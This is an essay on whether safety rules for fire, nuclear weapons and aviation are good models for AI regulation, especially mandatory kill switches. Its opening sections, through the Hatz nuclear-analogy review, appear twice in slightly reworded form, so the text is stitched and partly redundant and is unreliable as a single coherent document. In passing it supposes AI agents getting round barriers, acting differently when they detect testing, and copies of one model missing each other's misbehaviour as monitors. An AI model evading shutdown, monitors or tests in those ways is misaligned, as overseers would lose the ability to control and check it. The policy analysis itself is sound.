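# Fire Extinguishers, Launch Codes and Other Safety Rules as Models for Regulating AI

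## What an analogy with another safety regime claims

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from existing safety rules. Fire codes require the owners of many buildings to keep extinguishers, only a small number of people hold the nuclear launch codes, and airlines cannot carry passengers in a type of aircraft that no authority has certified. By the same reasoning, they argue, AI companies should have to fit their systems with an off switch. Rai's *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised two questions with the BBC in September 2026: whether the law should require a kill switch and whether a third party could verify it. Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had already turned the idea into a bill that July, the AI Kill Switch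 Act. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu calling such a switch "imperative".

All of these are safety mandates, meaning legal duties to install, test or follow a safeguard whether or not any harm has occurred. The source regime is the body of rules someone argues from, such as those for fire, nuclear or aviation safety. Whether a rule from a source regime would help with AI depends on why it works in that regime, which people who make the comparison often don't address.

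### The AI terms

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data. It stores what it has learned in a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and can copy the file as easily as any other very large file. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Training and running models takes processing power, or compute, most of which comes from data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips.

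A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable current models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act uses a revenue threshold of $500 million to identify these companies, which TechTarget expects will limit the bill mostly to major developers.

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that between 2023 and 2025 the company's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into a text editor, and that from 2025 agents wrote and edited code themselves, sometimes whole files. This change matters for safety rules because a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, while an agent can carry out a bad decision itself.

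An emergency shutdown is a mechanism that immediately stops an AI system, its training or its hardware. The press calls it a kill switch.

### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in certain known respects; the first has some further feature; therefore the second has that feature too, or one like it. The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. For safety rules it helps to write the reason into the first premise:

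1. Safeguard S works in the source regime because the hazard there has feature F.
2. AI has feature F.
3. So S would work for AI.

A fire extinguisher works because many building fires start small and in one spot, where a person nearby can reach the flames before they spread. Something similar might work on AI accidents if they also start small, in a place someone can reach. Otherwise, the success of extinguishers is no evidence about AI, however many other things fires and AI have in common.

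The argument depends mostly on the word "because." The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished an analogy's horizontal relations, which are the similarities and differences between the two domains, from its vertical relations, which hold among features within one domain, as when one feature causes another. Premise 1 states a vertical relation and premise 2 a horizontal one. People who argue from analogy tend to list many horizontal relations, and John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. The encyclopedia cites his argument as an example of very weak support. The resemblances were real, but nobody had shown that moons or rotation had much to do with life. *Analogical reasoning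 as an inference scheme* reports that Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, similarly objects that the common-sense guidelines for judging analogies rely too heavily on horizontal relations.

Likewise, a difference between the two domains defeats the argument only if it takes away F, and "disanalogy" here means a difference that does so. John Maynard Keynes called the known differences between two domains the negative analogy. For AI and almost any source regime that list is very long, but its length doesn't determine whether the argument fails.

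Three old British court cases show how this works. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The judges reasoned that the manufacturer owed her reasonable care because it could foresee the harm and she had no chance to examine the product first. In 1941 a court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. A lift is very different from a bottle of ginger beer, but the difference didn't matter because the passenger couldn't inspect the machinery either. Yet the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, even though a crane is far more like a lift than ginger beer is, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects.

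The analogy between an AI off switch and a factory kill switch holds for some models and fails for others. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) explains that kill switches are common on factory floors, where they stop a physical machine when something goes wrong. An AI model is software, but that difference is harmless, because people switch software off all the time. The article also describes a more serious difference, which is that AI systems run across many data centres in different parts of the world, with backups that save their work through an outage, so no single switch can stop them. Where a developer keeps the weights to itself, it can still cut off every customer, and Clark told the BBC that most major laboratories already have ways to "pull the plug". Where the weights are public, copies run on machines that nobody keeps a list of, and the developer has no way to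 switch them off. Anyone who says that "AI" has or lacks the feature an analogy depends on should therefore say which systems they mean.

A law can sometimes create F. For example, a duty to guard model weights against theft helps keep a model where someone can switch it off. And when an analogy fails, its conclusion may still be true. Lieu has an argument for his bill that doesn't depend on comparing AI to fires or warheads. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control directive to deal with two Anthropic models that it considered dangerous, and the company's models went offline. Lieu thinks the department improvised with the wrong tool. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he argues. A reader can accept this argument and still think fire extinguishers are a poor model for regulating AI.

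### Five conditions

What are the features on which the familiar safeguards depend? Five come up again and again.

1. The hazard does not work against its safeguard. A fire does not learn where the extinguisher hangs. An AI agent can at least in principle find its way round a barrier.
2. The hazard leaves time to act. Somebody has to notice the trouble, decide and respond before the damage is done.
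3. People can locate the hazard and keep it apart from ordinary use. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point doubts this for AI, which runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.
4. Smaller accidents have taught the rules. Aviation accepts that some failures will happen and invests heavily in learning from each one, as *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, points out. It adds that the governance of running models could take the same approach and has not yet committed to it.
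5. Someone can be trusted with the control. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would pull the trigger of an AI kill switch, what the switch would shut off and when its use would be justified.

No safeguard needs all five equally. An extinguisher depends on the first three and hardly at all on the fifth, since nobody can seize power with an extinguisher. Launch codes depend very heavily on the fifth. Licensing happens before the product reaches the public, so it can work even against a hazard that moves fast once released, provided that the examiners know what to test for. That knowledge has mostly come from accidents. Each safeguard has its own F, so a verdict on "the analogy with safety rules" as a whole is not very useful.

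### What an analogy can do without F

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, has systematically examined the most popular of these comparisons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation for lessons about AI. She searched scholarly databases and the web by keyword for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed their reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendations for AI. These rules suit a survey of lessons, but they favour authors who found something worth borrowing, so her finding that the comparison is useful may partly reflect how she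 selected the works.

The works fall into four problem areas. Some draw on the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first controls on the bomb. Toby Ord, for instance, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI laboratories cannot rely on secrecy to give them time for late safety work. Others deal with rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the fear of attacks on critical AI infrastructure deters any one state from seeking dominance through superintelligence. A third group considers international institutions, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and most of its authors stress how badly that model fits. The newest group studies domestic safety regulation, such as the licensing and inspection of reactors, and Hatz finds it "quite optimistic"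 that AI rules can build on proven frameworks.

The writers Hatz studies list the differences that critics usually raise: AI is software with uses throughout the economy, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, outsiders can hardly monitor it, and governments don't agree on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences, but her central finding is that many uses of the analogy hold up despite them, because they never required a close similarity.

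One such use is to supply concepts. Theories of deterrence and stability give researchers a precise language for rivalry over AI, including how it differs from the Cold War. Analogies can also provide warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one account in Hatz's review, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and the lesson for AI is that rivals won't sign a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Even a failed comparison is useful if it shows that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Finally, analogies can widen the options people take seriously. Statesmen once discussed an international monopoly on atomic energy, so a proposal for one on AI compute is at least not unthinkable.

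I think Hatz is right about this, and that it helps the off switch very little.

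## What an analogy with another safety regime claims

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from existing safety rules. Fire codes require the owners of many buildings to keep extinguishers, only a few people hold the nuclear launch codes, and airlines cannot carry passengers in an uncertified type of aircraft. Some then ask why AI companies should not have to fit their systems with an off switch. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised a similar question with the BBC in September 2026, asking whether the law should require a kill switch and whether a third party could verify it (Rai, *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder*). Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had already put the idea into a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that July. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch'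 after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu calling such a switch "imperative".

All of these are safety mandates, which are legal duties to install, test or follow a safeguard whether or not any harm has occurred. The source regime is the body of rules from which someone argues (fire, nuclear, aviation). Whether one of its rules would help with AI depends on why the rule helps where it already applies, and people who make the comparison often don't explain why.

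### The AI terms

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data. It stores what it has learned in a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and the file is as easy to copy as any other very large file. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Training and running models takes processing power, or compute, most of which comes from data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips.

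A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of the day, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a revenue threshold of $500 million, which TechTarget expects to limit the bill mostly to major developers.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how agents changed the company's own work. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into a text editor. From 2025, agents wrote and edited code themselves, sometimes whole files. This matters for safety rules because an agent can carry out a bad decision itself, while a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

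An emergency shutdown is a mechanism that immediately stops an AI system, its training or its hardware. The press calls it a kill switch.

### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument from analogy. Two things are alike in certain known respects; the first has some further feature; therefore the second has that feature too, or one like it. The premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. For safety rules it helps to write the reason into the first premise:

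1. Safeguard S works in the source regime because the hazard there has feature F.
2. AI has feature F.
3. So S would work for AI.

Fire extinguishers work because of F, which here is the fact that many building fires start small and in one spot, where a person nearby can reach the flames before they spread. Something like an extinguisher might work on AI accidents if they also start small, in a place someone can reach. Otherwise, the success of extinguishers is no evidence about AI, however many other things fires and AI have in common.

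The argument depends mostly on the word "because". The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished an analogy's horizontal relations, the similarities and differences between the two domains, from its vertical relations, which hold among features within one domain, as when one feature causes another. Premise 1 states a vertical relation and premise 2 a horizontal one. People who argue from analogy tend to list many horizontal relations, and John Stuart Mill even held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion. But the encyclopedia cites an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785 as an example of very weak support. Reid argued that other planets might hold life, since like Earth they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. The resemblances were real, but nobody had shown that moons or rotation had much to do with life. *Analogical reasoning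 as an inference scheme* reports a similar objection by the philosopher Paul Bartha, who thinks the common-sense guidelines for judging analogies rely too heavily on horizontal relations.

Likewise, a difference between the two domains defeats the argument only if it takes away F, and "disanalogy" here means a difference of that kind. John Maynard Keynes called the known differences between two domains the negative analogy. For AI and almost any source regime, that list is very long, but its length doesn't show that the argument fails.

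Three old British court cases show how this works. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The judges reasoned that the manufacturer owed her reasonable care because it could foresee the harm and she had no chance to examine the product first. In 1941 a court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to collapse. The differences between a lift and a bottle of ginger beer did not matter. Yet the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. That mattered more than the fact that a crane resembles a lift far more than ginger beer does.

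Kill switches are common on factory floors, where they stop a physical machine when something goes wrong, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) explains. A factory press is steel and an AI model is software, but that difference doesn't weaken the analogy, because people switch software off all the time. The article also describes a more serious difference: AI systems run across many data centres in different parts of the world, with backups that save their work through an outage, so there is no single plug to pull. Whether this defeats the analogy depends on the AI system. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can cut off every customer, and Clark told the BBC that most major laboratories already have ways to "pull the plug". If the weights are public, copies run on machines that nobody has a list of, and the developer has no way to switch them off. The same comparison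 can therefore hold for one model and fail for another, so anyone who says that "AI" does or does not have F should say which systems they mean.

A law can sometimes create F. A duty to guard model weights against theft, for instance, helps keep a model in places where someone can switch it off. Even when an analogy fails, its conclusion may still be true. Lieu, for example, has an argument for his bill that doesn't depend on comparisons with fires or warheads. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Lieu saw this as improvising with a tool that nobody had designed for AI, and argued, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure."

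### Five conditions

What are the features on which the familiar safeguards depend? Five come up again and again.

1. The hazard does not work against its safeguard. A fire does not learn where the extinguisher hangs. An AI agent can at least in principle find its way round a barrier.
2. The hazard leaves time to act. Somebody has to notice the trouble, decide and respond before the damage spreads.
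3. People can locate the hazard and keep it apart from ordinary use. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point doubts this for AI, which runs on phones and laptops as well as in data centres. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," she says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.
4. Smaller accidents have taught the rules. The aviation regime accepts some failures and puts heavy investment into learning from each one, as *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, points out. The paper finds no such commitment yet for AI.
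5. There is someone whom others can trust with the control. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would pull the trigger of an AI kill switch, what the switch would shut off and what would justify using it.

No safeguard depends on all five equally. An extinguisher depends on the first three and hardly at all on the fifth, because it can't be used to seize power. Launch codes depend very heavily on the fifth. Licensing happens before a product reaches the public, so it can cope with a hazard that moves fast later on, provided that the examiners know what to test for, and much of that knowledge comes from past accidents. Because each safeguard has its own F, a single verdict on "the analogy with safety rules" is not very useful.

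### What an analogy can do without F

Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, examines one of the most common comparisons in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation for lessons about AI. She searched scholarly databases and the web by keyword for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations for AI. These rules suit a survey of lessons, but they also favour authors who found something worth borrowing, which may partly explain why she reports that the comparison is useful.

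The works cover four areas. The first is the period from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI laboratories cannot count on secrecy to give them time for late safety work. The second area is rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the fear of attacks on critical AI infrastructure deters any one state from seeking dominance. The third is international institutions, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most authors in this area stress the limits of that model. The newest works are on domestic safety regulation, such as the oversight of reactors, and Hatz finds it "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks.

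The writers Hatz studies list the same differences that critics always raise. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, outsiders can hardly monitor it, and governments don't share a view of its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. Hatz accepts these differences, but her central finding is that many uses of the analogy still work despite them, because they never required a close similarity.

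One such use is to supply concepts. Theories of deterrence and stability give researchers precise terms for describing rivalry over AI, including how it differs from the Cold War. Another use is to warn. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it. According to one account in Hatz's review, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and the lesson for AI is that rivals won't sign a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Even a comparison that fails is useful if it shows that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. A third use is to widen the range of options people take seriously. Since statesmen once discussed an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, a similar proposal for AI compute is at least conceivable.

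Hatz makes a good case, but it does little to support the argument that AI kill switches should be compulsory because fire extinguishers are. That argument transfers a rule directly from one field to another, and Hatz herself says that direct transfer requires close similarity, so F is still necessary there.

### Who compares AI with what

Nuclear weapons are one of many analogies for AI. Matthijs Maas has collected 55 and sorted them into five categories, according to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), and his own review, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, distinguishes five stages at which metaphors shape technology and policy. The drafters of the European Union's AI Act drew on product safety law. The leaders of OpenAI proposed an international agency on the nuclear model in 2023. Opponents of regulation use analogies too. The investor David Sacks accused Anthropic's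 chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which has a section on "The Analogy Trap", attributes the failure of current policy models to the habit of seeing AI as another conventional tool.

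In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 10, 2026, Amodei writes that the best analogy at the current stage is to cars, airplanes or drugs, technologies that the economy needs and that can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

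He did not want binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because, he explains, nobody knew what form the risks would take, and rules written in advance might have imposed pointless work while missing the real dangers. This reasoning matches the fourth condition. He now argues for binding rules on the grounds that the risks have become definite, and his main evidence is the hacking ability of one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would say Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

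Amodei then writes that the most powerful systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole. Regulators might then need harsher measures. He does not specify which, and he warns against going further than the evidence supports.

In both comparisons, the shared feature is the scale of the possible harm. That is a reason to want a safeguard, but it doesn't show that an FAA-style test would find the danger in a model or that nuclear-style controls would contain it. *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder's reply to Amodei's essay, illustrates this gap. It uses the nuclear comparison to argue for global regulation and government ownership, and even suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic. Yet Daalder concedes that a bomb needs fissile material and heavy industry, which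 are hard to get and easy to see, while the barriers around advanced AI fall every month. A reader replied that nuclear control depended on exactly that chokepoint and that AI has none, an objection that concerns F whether or not it is right.

By November 2026, Amodei wanted more than aircraft-style rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he adds "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, and a slower pace for frontier development in general. Aviation offers little precedent for this, because the FAA certifies aircraft but does not limit how fast manufacturers develop better ones.

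## How fire safety rules work and what AI proposals take from them

Fire safety is the most familiar of the models for regulating AI, and comparisons often begin with the fire extinguisher. Fire safety relies on several safeguards that work in different ways. An extinguisher lets a person put out a small fire. An alarm warns people to leave. A sprinkler turns on without anyone operating it, because heat from the fire opens the nozzle above it. A fire-resistant wall keeps the fire in one room or building while people get out and firefighters get in. The fire code is the law that requires owners to install and maintain these safeguards and let inspectors check them.

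Extinguishers, sprinklers and fire-resistant walls each have a rough counterpart in AI. A worker who halts an agent that has started deleting the wrong files is like someone using an extinguisher. A program that watches the agent and automatically cuts off its access is closer to a sprinkler. Running the agent on a machine with no internet connection is like putting it behind a firewall, a term computer security borrowed from builders. The worker has to be nearby, paying attention and quick enough. The program doesn't need a worker present, but it does need a reliable sign of trouble. Sprinklers can rely on heat, but nobody has found a sign of a misbehaving AI agent that is nearly as dependable.

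### What the law requires of an extinguisher

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates safety in American workplaces. Its rule *Portable fire extinguishers* (29 CFR 1910.157) regulates a very simple device in detail. Employers must keep extinguishers charged and mount them where employees can reach them safely. For fires in ordinary materials such as wood and paper (Class A), an employee must never have to travel more than 75 feet to reach one. For flammable liquids (Class B), the limit is 50 feet from the hazard. Every extinguisher must be visually inspected once a month and serviced once a year, and most types need a pressure test every 5 or 12 years. While an extinguisher is away for servicing, the employer must provide equivalent protection. The rule also bans two toxic extinguishing chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and chlorobromomethane.

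An employer that expects employees to use the extinguishers must also teach them how to do so when they start work and at least once a year after that. The teaching covers what the rule calls "incipient stage" fire fighting, which means fighting fires that have only just begun.

The most interesting part of the rule for the AI comparison is an exemption for employers that have no extinguishers on the premises. They are exempt from the whole rule if they have an emergency action plan, a fire prevention plan and a written policy that everyone leaves immediately when the alarm sounds, unless another OSHA standard specifically requires an extinguisher. Employers that let only designated employees fight fires, and send everyone else out, don't have to meet the distance limits. Local fire codes may still require extinguishers, but federal workplace law lets employers substitute a good evacuation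 plan.

Evacuation works because a burning building stays where it is. A company that relies on an AI system can make a similar plan, for example by keeping staff who can do the work by hand if it has to stop using the system. But if an agent has broken into the computers of a hospital or a bank, the patients and customers can't escape by leaving. The exemption therefore covers much less for AI than for fire, and safety depends more on stopping or containing the problem.

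### Why an extinguisher helps only early

Fire engineers often approximate the growth of a fire with a simple formula:

Q = αt²

Q is the rate at which the fire gives off heat, in kilowatts (kW), t is the time in seconds since steady burning began, and α is a constant that depends on what is burning. By convention, a "fast" fire reaches 1,055 kW at 150 seconds. (The odd number is 1,000 British thermal units a second.) That fixes the constant:

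α = 1,055 / 150² ≈ 0.0469 kW/s²

After 60 seconds the fire gives off 0.0469 × 60², or about 169 kW. After 180 seconds it gives off 0.0469 × 180², or about 1,520 kW, which is nine times as much.

The formula also shows how much a fire can grow while an employee fetches an extinguisher from 75 feet away, OSHA's limit. Suppose the employee notices a fast fire at 30 seconds, when it gives off about 42 kW, and walks to the extinguisher and back at four feet a second. The trip takes about 38 seconds, by which time the fire has reached about 214 kW. An employee who notices the same fire at two minutes leaves a fire of 675 kW and returns to one of more than 1,160 kW, with the same amount of powder or foam to put it out. Real fires don't follow the curve exactly, since they may smoulder for a long time first and they level off when fuel or air runs short, but the early part of the curve is what matters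 to someone holding an extinguisher.

The Fire Industry Association, a British trade body, reported on surveys of extinguisher users in *93% of fires extinguished by Portable Fire Extinguishers 2022* (2022). It says that any extinguisher will put out a small fire, but that a fire that has grown too big is hard to tackle with any number of them.

### How often the devices work

The same association found in 2003 that extinguishers put out 80 percent of the fires people fought with them, and that three-quarters of the fires needed no call to the fire service, according to its article *The FIA promotes benefits of portable extinguishers* (2016). The Fire Industry Association's *Fire Extinguisher Use Survey* (2022) reports a success rate of 93.5 percent for 2021.

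That second figure is probably too high. It comes from 108 responses, which service technicians collected when they found that an extinguisher had been used, and a technician is much less likely to be servicing extinguishers in a building that has burned down. The technicians also belonged to four trade associations with an interest in the answer. Still, the results for untrained users are quite reassuring. Only 52 percent of the users had any training, so about 52 people had none, and the extinguisher failed in only about seven fires. Even if all seven failures happened to untrained people, about 45 of the 52 succeeded.

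Fire and Emergency New Zealand, the national fire service, cites broader research covering all fires in commercial premises. Members of the public put out 80 percent of these fires early on, without firefighters, and used an extinguisher in 90 percent of those cases. They therefore used extinguishers to put out about 72 percent of all the fires.

The data on sprinklers are better because American fire departments report on the fires they attend. NFPA Journal (2022), the magazine of the National Fire Protection Association, reports that sprinklers operated in 92 percent of the fires large enough to set them off between 2015 and 2019. When they operated, they controlled the fire 96 percent of the time, or about 88 percent overall. In 77 percent of the fires where sprinklers operated, only one opened. Home sprinklers did slightly better between 2017 and 2021, controlling 93 percent of the fires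 large enough to trigger them, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners*.

Sprinklers also keep fires small. Xplorlabs' *Fire Sprinkler Use and Efficiency* (2024) reports that 94 percent of fires in buildings with sprinklers stayed in the room or on the object where they started. NFPA Journal (2024) puts the share below three-quarters in homes without them. Pennsylvania's page adds that the death rate in home fires is 89 percent lower when sprinklers are present. Some of that difference surely has other causes, because a house with sprinklers is likely to be newer and to have better alarms and walls. Most buildings don't have sprinklers, and only 11 percent of the structure fires that American fire departments attended were in buildings that did.

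Nobody can yet produce figures like these for AI safeguards. The fire figures depend on tens of thousands of similar fires a year, a standard form for reporting them and a clear meaning of "put out". A company can report how often its monitoring program stops a staged attack in a test, but that is closer to a laboratory trial of a sprinkler than to a record of its performance in real fires.

### How fires, insurers and laboratories made the codes

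For most of history, cities often burned. *No silver bullet*, a Roots of Progress essay by Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, lists great fires from Rome in AD 64 to Tokyo in 1923, including several each in London, New York and Boston. Early fire rules were crude; medieval towns, for example, made people cover their fires at a set hour each evening. The word "curfew" comes from the French for "cover the fire".

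Crawford attributes the improvement in fire safety to many changes. Steam pumps threw more water than hand pumps, and hydrants supplied them with water. Cities replaced rowdy volunteers with professional firefighters. Telegraphs and later telephones carried the alarm faster than a watchman could run, and smoke detectors made watchmen unnecessary. Builders moved from wood to brick, stone and concrete, and building codes specified how thick walls had to be and which tests materials had to pass. By the early 1900s, fires in advanced countries seldom spread beyond a single building.

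Electricity is the most relevant part of this history for a new technology. Electric light at first made buildings more dangerous, even though it replaced candles and gas lamps, because the wiring and electrical products were shoddy. Fire insurers responded by creating Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products and labeled those that passed. Buyers came to value the label highly. Crawford notes that arson now causes more fires than either electronics or appliances.

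Many of the other fire safety rules came from disasters. After fires at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago in 1903 and the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York in 1911, codes required enough exits to empty a whole building, doors that stay unlocked and open outwards, and furnishings that don't burn easily. Until then, people had worried more about protecting buildings than occupants.

The owners of the Winecoff Hotel in Atlanta made the same mistake a generation later. They advertised it as "absolutely fireproof", as a reader of The Roots of Progress recounts, and in 1946 the deadliest hotel fire in American history killed 119 people there. The steel frame survived, so the advertisement was true in a narrow sense, but the frame didn't protect the guests. The interior burned, a single staircase served all fifteen floors, and the hotel had no sprinklers or fire escapes. New safety regulations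 followed.

### What AI proposals borrow

Crawford applies this lesson to AI, where he expects safety to come gradually from many layers of defence that combine products, techniques and norms, with no single layer sufficient by itself. He writes that "we should embrace every idea that can provide any increment of security," and objects to a habit he sees among people who work on AI safety of dismissing any measure that wouldn't hold against the most powerful AI imaginable.

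Each added layer of protection can reduce the chance that all of them fail. Sprinklers fail to control about 12 percent of the fires large enough to set them off. If firefighters arrive too late in 20 percent of cases, and the two failures are independent, both happen in 0.12 × 0.20, or 2.4 percent, of those fires. But failures often aren't independent. An earthquake can start a fire, break the water main that feeds the sprinklers and block the road to the fire station. AI layers can also share a weakness. If a company uses one model to do a job and a copy of that model to watch for misbehaviour, both may miss the same problem, in which case the copy adds very little protection.

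Crawford grants that weak measures can create a false sense of security, that disasters often reveal vulnerabilities nobody had seen, and that some disasters may be too terrible to learn from. The last point is a serious problem for his own argument. The rest of the country could learn from the Chicago fire of 1871 because it survived. One of his readers objects that earlier technologies developed slowly and locally, while the effects of AI can be global at once. Another points out that people understand AI much less well than they understand fire. These objections don't make layers of protection a bad idea, but they make it less likely that AI will get them as cities did, by adding them after successive disasters.

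People also disagree about which layer deserves the most effort. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, January 2025) claims that detection is more important than prevention. It discusses technical ways to prevent large-scale harm from AI that companies have already deployed, and grants that technical means alone can't deal with harms such as mass surveillance. The history of fire gives detection a good deal of support, since an early warning saves minutes when the fire is still small. But Crawford ranks prevention above fighting fires, and removing fuel above removing sparks, because a city that relies on nobody ever dropping a candle will eventually burn.

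One of Crawford's readers suggests an approach to AI that comes close to removing the fuel. Many stories about dangerous AI involve a system that hacks into other computers. The reader argues that making the AI itself safe may be intractable, but making computers that no AI can hack looks much more tractable. This is more a hope than a plan, because existing barriers have had errors and the methods for proving that software has none are still impractical. It also wouldn't prevent harms that don't involve hacking, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon.

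Underwriters Laboratories is the most specific model for AI testing. Amodei's plan for third-party testing has the same basic structure, and Clark's question about whether a third party could verify a kill switch also concerns what a test laboratory can do. But testing electrical products was easier. Engineers knew to look for overheating, sparks and shocks, and a toaster works the same way in a laboratory as in a kitchen, while an AI system may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested.

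Insurers also backed the laboratory, without any law requiring them to. They paid when buildings burned, so they wanted fewer fires. They could tell from claims in many cities which products were causing fires, and they could charge careless owners more or refuse to cover them. An AI insurer could play the same role if courts or statutes made AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause, since otherwise the companies would have little to insure. The insurer would also need enough claims to set a price. Both conditions seem achievable for common accidents, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, so the fire model may work well for them.

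Relying on insurers to set safety standards works much less well for catastrophes. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of insurance companies, and once a loss exceeds an insurer's assets, the insurer has no financial reason to care how much larger it gets. A disaster on the scale Amodei worries about would exceed the assets of the whole industry. Private insurers might therefore write good standards for frequent AI accidents but give hardly any attention to the catastrophes that prompt calls for kill switches.

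### Whether AI has a fire alarm

Arguments about AI also use the fire alarm as an analogy, starting from a psychology experiment. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) had students fill out a questionnaire in a room, then let smoke in through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75 percent reported it. When three students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, even after it had filled the room, according to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico. In a third version, each subject sat with actors told to act unconcerned about the smoke. Only one of ten subjects reported it, and the other nine stayed for the full six minutes, according to the psychologists' account quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*.

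The 38 percent reporting rate for groups of three is worse than it looks, because any one of the three students could have raised the alarm. If each had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke regardless of company, all three would stay silent only about 1.6 percent of the time (0.25³), so about 98 percent of groups should have reported it.

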